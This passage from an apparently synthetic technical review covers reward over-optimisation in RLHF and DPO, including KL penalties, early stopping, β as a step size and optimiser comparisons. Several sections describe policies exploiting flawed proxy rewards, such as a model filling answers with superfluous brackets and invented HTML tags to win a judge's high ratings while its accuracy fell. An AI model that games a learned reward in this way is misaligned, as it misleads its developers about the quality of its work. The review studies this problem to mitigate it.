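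PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues write that this limit appears to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they do not know why. The idealised theory predicts no difference between the two restraints, so an explanation would have to come from how PPO behaves in a real network. They report no runs that vary the limit, so the effect still needs to be tested.

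### Whether the equivalence holds up

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with newer models, and their results are mixed.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. Its gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate these scores, then trained policies against those judges with GRPO. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually over-optimised. Larger judges delayed the decline in the gold-standard score and raised its peak, as larger proxies had in 2022.

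Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest judge of this kind, which has 14 billion parameters, with no KL penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Gold scores fell in a similar way in all five runs. They consider this consistent with the 2022 finding, and it confirms that a penalty does not reliably prevent over-optimisation. But a similar decline is a weaker result than the 2022 one, which was that runs at the same KL divergence have the same gold reward. If a penalty worked like well-timed stopping, it should also have halted the policy before gold scores fell, and none of these weights did.

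Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested PPO with several penalty strengths, using a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and three proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. With a penalty, gold reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed near its starting point. Their proposed alternative treats tokens as worthless if they would be unlikely in the reward model's training data. With this method, gold reward was still rising at KL divergences where it had begun to fall under the penalty.

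Their explanation fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion about unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues paired answers produced during training with answers from the starting policy, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same answer higher. The models agreed on 76% of pairs when all the tokens in the answers fitted the training data, and on 58% when some did not. In ordinary training, out-of-place tokens became much more frequent as over-optimisation set in. Distance from the starting policy only roughly indicates how much an answer differs from the reward model's training data, so a rule based on distance alone ends training for some policies that could safely have been trained further.

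The strongest evidence against the equivalence is in a part of the work by Ackermann and colleagues that does not involve reference resets. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on everyday instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and also judging the results. They stopped every run early on the basis of its win rate during training. If a KL penalty only selects an earlier point on the same curve, it should add little to a run that already stops at a good point. It added a good deal:

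| Win rate against reference answers | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Early stopping and tuned KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The result could have other explanations. The runs with a penalty had an extra setting to tune, and the table compares the best result of each procedure, not policies at equal KL divergence. Early stopping may also have missed the true peak because the stopping point was chosen from a noisy win rate. Still, a developer who relied on early stopping alone would have had a worse model at all three sizes.

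The reference resets, which no fixed penalty strength could match, provide similar evidence. Changing the training procedure can raise the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, so the curve depends on more than the reward model.

Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues used school mathematics problems, so a program could check the solutions and no gold model was needed. The training reward came from a judge, a small language model that rated solutions from 1 to 5 and could give high ratings to wrong ones, although this is not preference fine-tuning. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 55.5% after training with a KL penalty, and 1.9% after training without one. In a run with a smaller model and no penalty, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's ratings kept rising, and the model began to fill its answers with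 superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the later loss of accuracy, but the final accuracies do not show whether it would have worked as well as the penalty.

### Why KL divergence cannot rank optimisers

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step instead modifies the result of the previous step. Gold reward therefore rises and then falls at much larger KL divergences under PPO.

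PPO's smaller gain per unit of KL divergence does not show that it optimises more gently. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare methods. For example, a KL limit taken from best-of-n would stop PPO long before its true reward peaks.

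PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. At first PPO needs more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. PPO therefore produced the better model, although best-of-n stayed closer to the starting policy.

Proxy reward is also a flawed measure for comparing optimisers. One method that Dai and colleagues tested, constrained PPO, tries to avoid over-optimisation by holding the proxy reward near a level chosen in advance. The proxy reward stayed near that level, but the gold reward kept changing. Where a gold reward is available, the safest way to compare two optimisers is by the highest gold reward each one reaches.

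### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how their coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

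$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Whichever is smaller, the amount of optimisation or the amount of data, limits what a developer can gain. Beyond a certain point, increasing only one of them doesn't help.

They derive this from a simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, and its expected gain still cannot exceed

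$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from data depends on how many answers were compared. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and it gives the policy no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers, and the highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

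They prove that the amount of optimisation limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The square-root bound accounts for the early part of the 2022 best-of-n curve, where gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

A policy can come close to the combined limit if a developer uses all $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. The policy can then choose the best relevant answer from the complete ranking. The square root has little effect because it only halves the logarithm. For large $K$ and $M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, even when the judgements are noisy.

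To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 answers to each from a small Qwen3 model. This gave them up to 300,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each trained proxy.

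For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten datasets, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a line in $M$. The results were similar when the experimenters replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the exact KL-penalised optimum, and when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. The evidence for taking the square root of $\log M$ is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. With the smallest proxy, $\log M$ did almost as well without the square root (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root.

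Returns to data are therefore slow. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $M$ grows 500-fold but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

The law also suggests stopping at a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$. This stopping point rises by 2.3 units with each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, the ideal n grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

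This has several gaps as a practical stopping rule. It depends on $p$, which describes how well comparisons for some prompts carry over to others, and a developer has no obvious way to measure $p$. With 100,000 comparisons, the rule gives a KL divergence of 11.5 if $p$ is 1, but 6.9 if $p$ is 0.01. The experiment also did not test the rule, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each reward model by looking at the gold reward. They fitted the height of the peak, not its position. For the largest dataset, a $p$ of 1 would put the recommended stopping point at a KL divergence of 12.6, well beyond the 8 that best-of-n reaches at n = 8,192.

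The model also contains no over-optimisation in the strict sense. Its proofs assume that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so any policy's proxy reward equals its true reward on average. Under that assumption, optimising past $\log(pM)$ brings almost no benefit but does no harm. The harm in real experiments comes from proxies that do not meet this assumption, and the law does not describe how quickly that harm sets in.

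Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that reselect or reweight answers from a fixed policy, and left policy training to future work. Since PPO reaches the same gold reward at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, stopping a PPO run at a KL divergence of $\log(pM)$ would probably be much too early.

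## When quality peaks during DPO training

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that quality would rise and fall as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically, for DPO, IPO and a similar but slightly older method, SLiC.

### The first measurements

SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ), where Δ is the margin, so a pair stops contributing once βΔ reaches 1, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin. The version of IPO in these experiments uses (βΔ − 1)², which is smallest when βΔ is 1.

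The researchers used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each model on summaries, then ran one pass through the comparisons for each combination of loss and β, with seven values of β. To measure true quality, they used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the human-written ones in the dataset, and calculated the models' win rate. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better.

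For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. This happened both across runs with different values of β and within single runs. Some runs peaked after only a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising.

The paper is inconsistent about which runs peaked this early. According to its main text, they were the ones with wider KL budgets, meaning a low β that let the policy move far from the reference policy. But according to an appendix caption about the two smaller models, the decline after the first quarter was most marked under a low KL budget. The main text's version fits the other results better, because a run that moves away from the reference policy quickly should pass the peak sooner.

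A quarter of the data is very little training. With batches of 128 comparisons, a full pass takes about 720 updates, so the peak came at around update 180. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 updates. If it stayed constant afterwards, these runs had used only about a sixth of their total step size by their best checkpoint. The checkpoints were far apart, though, so the true peak may have been somewhat earlier or later.

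The decline began during the first pass through the data, when the model sees each comparison only once, so repeating the same examples cannot have caused it.

Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape that had fitted best-of-n, did about equally well. The fit therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but it gives little evidence about the cause.

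They saw the same pattern with DPO and SLiC on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They lacked the computing power to test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Which runs declined most

The 1B model, the smallest, did worst. At the same values of β, it moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed almost none.

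IPO degraded least of the three losses, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument about finite margins. But IPO runs also tended to end at a lower KL divergence for the same β, so part of the advantage may be that they stayed closer to the reference model.

SLiC performed much like DPO, even though, like IPO, it stops widening a pair's margin at a finite point. One possible reason is that SLiC, unlike IPO, does not shrink a margin that has passed its target. Updates for other pairs can widen a margin past that point because all pairs share the network's parameters.

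Length explains only part of the decline. When training included a length penalty, the 2.8B model's quality still rose and then fell, perhaps even more sharply. At low KL divergence, the model also had a lower win rate with the penalty than without it.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's answers predicted DPO's implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the 1B model than for the larger ones. At every model size, it was also a better predictor for models that had stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference policy. If so, stopping early could leave a model more dependent on length, although its answers may still be shorter than they would have become with more training.

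### Probability on answers that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can minimise DPO's loss. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected answer 40% each:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Trained policy A | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% |
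| Trained policy B | 4% | 0.4% | 95.6% |

Both trained policies favour the preferred answer by 10 to 1, so they have the same loss. Policy A is what a developer would expect from training, but Policy B almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged. IPO and SLiC also give both policies the same loss, since their losses depend only on the margin too.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. Each comparison constrains only one difference between two log-probabilities, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens.

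To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem. The network made three choices in a row, with three options each, so there were only 27 possible sequences and they could track the probability of every one. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single comparison between two of them.

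With all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to sequences outside the training data and became concentrated on a few of them. The probability of the preferred sequence often fell substantially as well. The results were similar for β between 0.01 and 0.5. DPO's results varied a lot between repeated runs, and in some the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. This variation would be expected if the loss has many minimisers and chance determines which one a run approaches.

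Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe the same weakness in terms of coverage. For a policy that always gives the same answer, their coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that answer's share of the data. In one of their simulations, the best of three answers made up 93% of the data and the others 4% and 3%. The coefficient is 1.08 for the policy that always gives the best answer, but 33 for the one that always gives the rarest. The amount of data needed depends on the first number for an algorithm that discounts rarely seen answers, but on the second for DPO, because the policy can shift towards any rare answer whose quality is overestimated.

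An appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper adds an explanation at the level of tokens, which also gives β a role. In this account, a DPO policy implicitly assigns a value to each partial answer:

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

The sum runs over every next token $y$, and $q(y)$ is the token's reward plus the value of what follows it. When β is large, $V$ is close to the average of $q$ under the reference policy. When β is small, it is close to the highest $q$ of any token. Suppose a common token has a 99% probability and a $q$ of 1, while a rare token that never appeared in the comparisons has a 1% probability and a mistaken $q$ of 2. Then $V$ is 1.02 at β = 1 but 1.54 at β = 0.1. Errors about untested tokens therefore have more effect on the values of earlier tokens when β is low. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and do not test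 it separately.

These arguments show only that DPO can move probability to bad answers. Almost every answer a language model writes, good or bad, is absent from its training data, so the model cannot improve without moving some probability to unseen answers. Rafailov and colleagues accept this and argue that the problem is moving too much.

The argument about undetermined probabilities also does not explain why large models declined less than small ones, or IPO less than DPO, because it applies equally to all of them. It does explain why stopping early could help. Training starts from the reference policy, which gives sensible probabilities to answers outside the data, and a short run has less time to change them.

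### Why preferred answers become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers along with the rejected ones. For Hugging Face's public model *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, for example, the average implicit reward on held-out comparisons was −0.86 for preferred answers and −1.53 for rejected ones. Training made both less likely, and the margin grew only because the probability of the rejected answers fell further. The implicit reward is the change in log-probability multiplied by β, so −0.86 means that the log-probability of preferred answers fell by an average of 8.6 if β was 0.1, or 86 if it was 0.01.

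This looks like a fault, but some decline is expected even when training goes well. In the usual procedure, developers first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, so those answers resemble samples from the reference policy. If $h(y_w)$ again stands for the change in a preferred answer's log-probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(y_w)\big] \approx -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

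The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes in any way. (This KL divergence averages over the reference policy's answers, whereas the one in the RLHF objective averages over the trained policy's.)

For example, suppose that half of the preferred answers in a dataset are excellent and half are merely better than a poor alternative, and that the reference policy produces both kinds equally often. If training raises the share of excellent answers in the model's output to 80%, the log-probability of the excellent ones rises by 0.47 and that of the others falls by 0.92. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls by 0.22, even though the model has improved.

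Rafailov and colleagues found that as the likelihood of held-out preferred answers fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped, much as it did when the KL divergence grew. A falling likelihood therefore does not by itself show that a run has gone wrong. A developer who stopped as soon as preferred answers became less likely would give up most of the improvement.

The approximation is less convincing when the preferred answers come from other models. The Hugging Face model started from a version of Mistral 7B trained to imitate the UltraChat dataset, and its comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from a range of models. If the preferred answers are better than the reference policy's usual answers, an improving policy could well make them more likely. If they become less likely instead, there must be some further cause, such as probability moving to answers outside the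 data.

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests how the decline might do damage. DPO lowers the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, which suppresses all of that answer's features, including good ones such as the end-of-text marker. If training makes that marker less likely, answers get longer, a common side effect of DPO. But preferred answers end with the same marker, and training makes it more likely there, so the net effect depends on the data. The length bias in many preference datasets may also make answers longer.

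### Runs that gained from longer training

Other developers found that a full pass was too short. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts and uses GPT-4's ratings to decide which answers are better. After one pass, the model ordered every training pair correctly, which is a clear sign of overfitting. Yet its scores on two chat benchmarks kept improving:

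| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

On AlpacaEval, nearly all of the gain came after the first pass. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output. Some of the later gain may therefore reflect length more than quality. The one-pass and three-pass models also came from separate runs, each with a learning rate that decayed until the end of the run, so the one-pass model is not an early checkpoint of the three-pass model.

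Three passes took about 6,000 updates. The Pythia runs that peaked earliest did so after about 180 updates, with the same maximum learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and larger batches. The Pythia runs therefore show that quality can decline without the model memorising the comparisons, and memorising them does not always cause a decline.

Longer DPO training made the model worse if supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one pass. Tunstall and colleagues do not explain why, but the finding means that the best length for a DPO run depends on the fine-tuning before it.

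Hugging Face later revised the recipe. According to *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, a few thousand of the preference labels were wrong, and a bug had cut the supervised fine-tuning short. After correcting both problems, the developers found that one pass with β = 0.01 performed about as well as the original three passes with β = 0.1.

Lowering β can plausibly replace extra passes. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.27 once the margin reaches 10. With β = 0.01, this takes a margin of 100, so each pair keeps changing the policy for much longer. Lowering β also shrinks the gradient, but AdamW largely cancels this, so the policy can move further in a single pass. But because the labels and the starting model changed at the same time, we can't tell how much of the result was due to β.

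### Newer models

Barla and colleagues trained for longer than the Zephyr team and did find a peak. They applied DPO to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B from the Tülu 3 project and a published version of Zephyr's starting model. They used UltraFeedback and a β of 0.1, as the Zephyr team had. After each pass through the data, Llama 3 70B compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the same model before DPO. For every starting model, the win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply.

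Zephyr's steady improvement may therefore mean only that the experiment ended before the decline. The two set-ups differ too much to be certain. Barla and colleagues left the original weights frozen and trained small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), with a learning rate 20 times higher:

| | Updates per pass | Maximum learning rate | β | When quality was highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | about 720 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | seven values | After a quarter of a pass in some runs |
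| Tunstall and colleagues | about 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | After three passes, the most they tried |
| Barla and colleagues | about 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | After the first few passes |

The later declines also have more than one possible explanation. By then, Barla and colleagues' models had seen every comparison several times, so ordinary overfitting may have contributed in a way it could not in the Pythia runs.

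Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, found a similar peak in quality within a single pass, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method is related to DPO but has no reference policy. It measures the margin as the difference in average log-probability per token, and it stops training on a pair once this margin reaches a target. As they raised the target from 0 to 1 across six settings, the average margin increased, while the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose and then fell. The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results, with the average margin in place of the distance from the reference policy.

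The method in effect stops training early on each pair separately. With a target of 0.4, 48% of pairs had passed it by update 200 of 467, and 58% by update 400, so about half of the data no longer affected training. Lowering the target from 1.0 to 0.2 during the run improved results more than a fixed target did, while keeping it very high or very low throughout did worse. The researchers think the model benefits from strong updates early on, when it still underfits, and that a lower target limits overfitting later.

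Different aspects of quality can also peak at different times, which a single win rate doesn't show. *POET* (2025) used DPO to train models that rewrite a user's request before passing it to an image generator. Image quality, aesthetics and the match between image and text all improved during the first full pass through the data, which took six rounds of about 10,000 examples each. In later rounds the match kept improving, but image quality and aesthetics got worse and the average win rate fell. A developer who cared mainly about accurate images would therefore have reason to train for longer than one who cared mainly about attractive ones.

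### One pass as a default

DPO runs commonly make one pass through the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues did this, as did RePO and the revised Zephyr recipe, and *POET* recommends it based on its own results. Lambert adds that DPO caught on only after developers had found suitable data and "surprisingly low learning rates". A typical DPO run is short and takes small steps, so it is already a fairly weak form of optimisation.

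Stopping after one pass over the data is arbitrary, however. Doubling a dataset doubles the number of updates in a pass, but the theory gives no reason to expect the best number of updates to double too. In Aouad and colleagues' model of best-of-n, for instance, the amount of optimisation that a dataset can support grows only with the logarithm of its size.

The best training length also depends on the data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public DPO datasets using the same training settings. In four of them, an independent reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be due to reward model errors or near-ties, but a long run has more noise to fit when many labels are wrong.

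The same settings can also suit one model and harm another. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset of programming comparisons, its score on the HumanEval programming test rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B gained about as much on HumanEval, rising from 72.7 to 84.5, and its ARC score barely changed. Djuhera and colleagues report only final scores, so the Llama model may have been better overall at some earlier checkpoint. Comparing datasets at a fixed training length disadvantages those that need a shorter or longer run.

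## Comparing step sizes, update rules and algorithms

A fair test of a weaker optimiser compares policies at equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward, but most experiments on step sizes and update rules compare only the final models.

### β as a hidden step size

In DPO it is hard even to change one setting at a time, because β also multiplies the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows. Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively stops once this slope falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that makes a real run stall, including noise between batches, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting the slope equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

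$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

If β is 2τ or less, the slope starts at or below the tolerance and the policy never moves from the reference policy. As β increases beyond 2τ, the final margin rises steeply, peaks when β is about 4.6τ, and then declines. With τ = 0.0006, the formula gives a margin of about 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

Kruzhilov checked this shape by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements, with plain SGD. Every run made six passes through the data at the same learning rate:

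| β | Margin from the formula, τ = 0.0006 | Measured average margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |

If a developer lowered β from 0.0025 to 0.0005 in this setting, the policy would hardly move from the reference policy, even though the developer might expect it to move further.

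The measured margins are about a third of what the formula gives, because the formula gives the maximum for a single pair and the measurements average over many pairs. The policy also moved somewhat at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, partly from the position of the peak, and so describes the agreement as a check of internal consistency, not a test on new data. The formula applies only if training stalls before the steps run out.

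AdamW mostly hides the effect because its rescaling cancels the factor β. The cancellation fails only when gradients are comparable in size to the tiny constant AdamW uses to avoid dividing by zero. In two of Kruzhilov's set-ups, this constant would halve the first steps at β values of roughly 0.00001 and 0.0000007, far below those developers use.

With SGD, however, a new loss function can look better or worse than DPO just because its gradients are a different size. The original form of IPO has a starting slope of 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1. DPO's is 0.05, so IPO's first steps would be 200 times as large at the same learning rate. Kruzhilov proposes dividing DPO's loss by β. When he adjusted the learning rate to compensate, the two losses produced models with no significant difference in quality over eight pairs of runs, as expected if the losses differ only in step size.

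### Equal losses, different models

Comparing two DPO runs at the same loss is not fair if they use different values of β, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has widened the gap between the answers twice as much.

Kruzhilov ran into this when training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD. One setting had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other had twice the β and half the learning rate, so that the margins grew at about the same speed at first:

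| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss on held-out comparisons | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for answer length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Prompts with all checkable instructions followed (IFEval) | 78.2% | 79.8% |

These are averages over four runs per setting, and the win-rate gap of about 14 points is far larger than the variation between runs. The policy that stayed closer to the reference policy was clearly better, but it would have been impossible to tell this from the loss.

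This is good evidence that staying closer to the reference policy can help, but weak evidence that the gentler setting produces a better model at the same distance from it. Kruzhilov compared the two settings' win rates at very different distances. After half a pass through the data, the run with β = 0.01 already had a KL divergence of 0.47, more than the other run reached in six passes. An early checkpoint of the β = 0.01 run, saved at a divergence of 0.28, might have done just as well as the other run's final model.

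### Learning rates across model sizes

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they tried every combination of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added further settings where a model seemed to need them. They tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and seven automatically scored benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science.

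For the 4B model, the best setting scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which means the better model should win about 85% of direct comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the starting checkpoint, while the worst settings left the model below it. The choice of learning rate and β therefore made more difference than the decision to use DPO.

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models got larger. A larger network has more parameters, so a smaller change to each of them can move its answers just as far. The lower learning rate therefore does not necessarily mean that larger models need weaker optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that small models drifted furthest at a given β and declined soonest, so it would be odd if larger models were more fragile.

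Mahadik and colleagues also found that the best β for overall performance was 0.01, the lowest value in the shared grid, at every model size. For the 4B model, the best chat results came from combining this β with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. This combination of a weak penalty and small steps is hard to describe as either strong or weak optimisation. The best setting for the automatically scored benchmarks had the same β but a learning rate five times as high.

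The best settings also differed between datasets. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced their main dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, with UltraFeedback, the larger models did best at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest learning rate tested. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that was best on Dolci-Instruct-DPO was the worst of those compared on UltraFeedback.

Run length may explain part of this reversal. Runs on the first dataset lasted about 2,000 steps and those on UltraFeedback about 480. If the learning rate were constant, its sum over 480 steps at 4 × 10⁻⁶ would be nearly the same as over 2,000 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁶. In the idealised theory of early stopping, this sum determines how far training gets, so the higher rate on UltraFeedback may have made up for the shorter runs. The datasets also differ in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect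 of run length.

The main results compare the final models from each setting, not models at equal KL divergence, so a setting that ended badly could have produced a good model earlier in training. The intermediate checkpoints partly address this. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 for the largest. Most of the bad settings were therefore already behind fairly early, but they may still have peaked in the first third of training, as some of the Pythia runs did. Each setting also had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

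### Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW

Changing the update rule tests more directly whether a simpler optimiser finds a different kind of solution. In the earlier example with an exploitative answer, the plain gradient did better than the natural gradient because it was slow to raise the probability of rare answers. If something similar happens in language models, plain SGD might exploit a flawed reward less than AdamW does.

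Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared the two optimisers in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Most of their runs used GRPO. When they allowed answers of up to 8,000 tokens, the average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks were close:

| | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 |

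On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored more than 8 percentage points higher with SGD. In a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic tasks, it scored 0.6 or 1.5 points lower with SGD, depending on the length limit. The two optimisers also performed similarly under PPO.

These results are surprising because SGD usually trains large language models badly. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that two features of AdamW matter less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. The first is a separate step size for each parameter, which helps when gradient sizes differ widely between parameters. AdamW's record of gradient sizes varied about 22 times less in reinforcement learning. The second is momentum, which keeps part of each update going in the direction of earlier ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the accumulated direction almost matched that of the newest gradient (cosine similarity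 0.997). The similarity was about zero in reinforcement learning, so momentum added little useful direction.

In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters by more than a small threshold, while SGD changed about 0.01%, or fewer than a million out of 8 billion. SGD makes only tiny updates to parameters with small gradients, and rounding erases many of these updates.

The two optimisers were about equally strong, since SGD raised the reward about as much as AdamW did and needed a much higher learning rate to do so. The number of changed parameters is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, so it is not good evidence that SGD is gentler or safer.

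More importantly, these experiments could not have detected a difference in over-optimisation. A program checked whether each solution was correct, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and a higher reward meant a better result. If anything, the scores give little sign that SGD fails to learn rare correct solutions, the weakness that protected the policy in the three-answer example. But the tasks may not have tested this much, because neither optimiser can learn from solutions that the policy never samples. To find out whether SGD reduces over-optimisation, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a learned reward model, tune both learning rates, and track a separate gold reward.

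### Penalties on rejected answers

Two modifications of DPO suggest that much of the damage comes from how DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. If so, a developer who made those updates less destructive could keep optimising hard.

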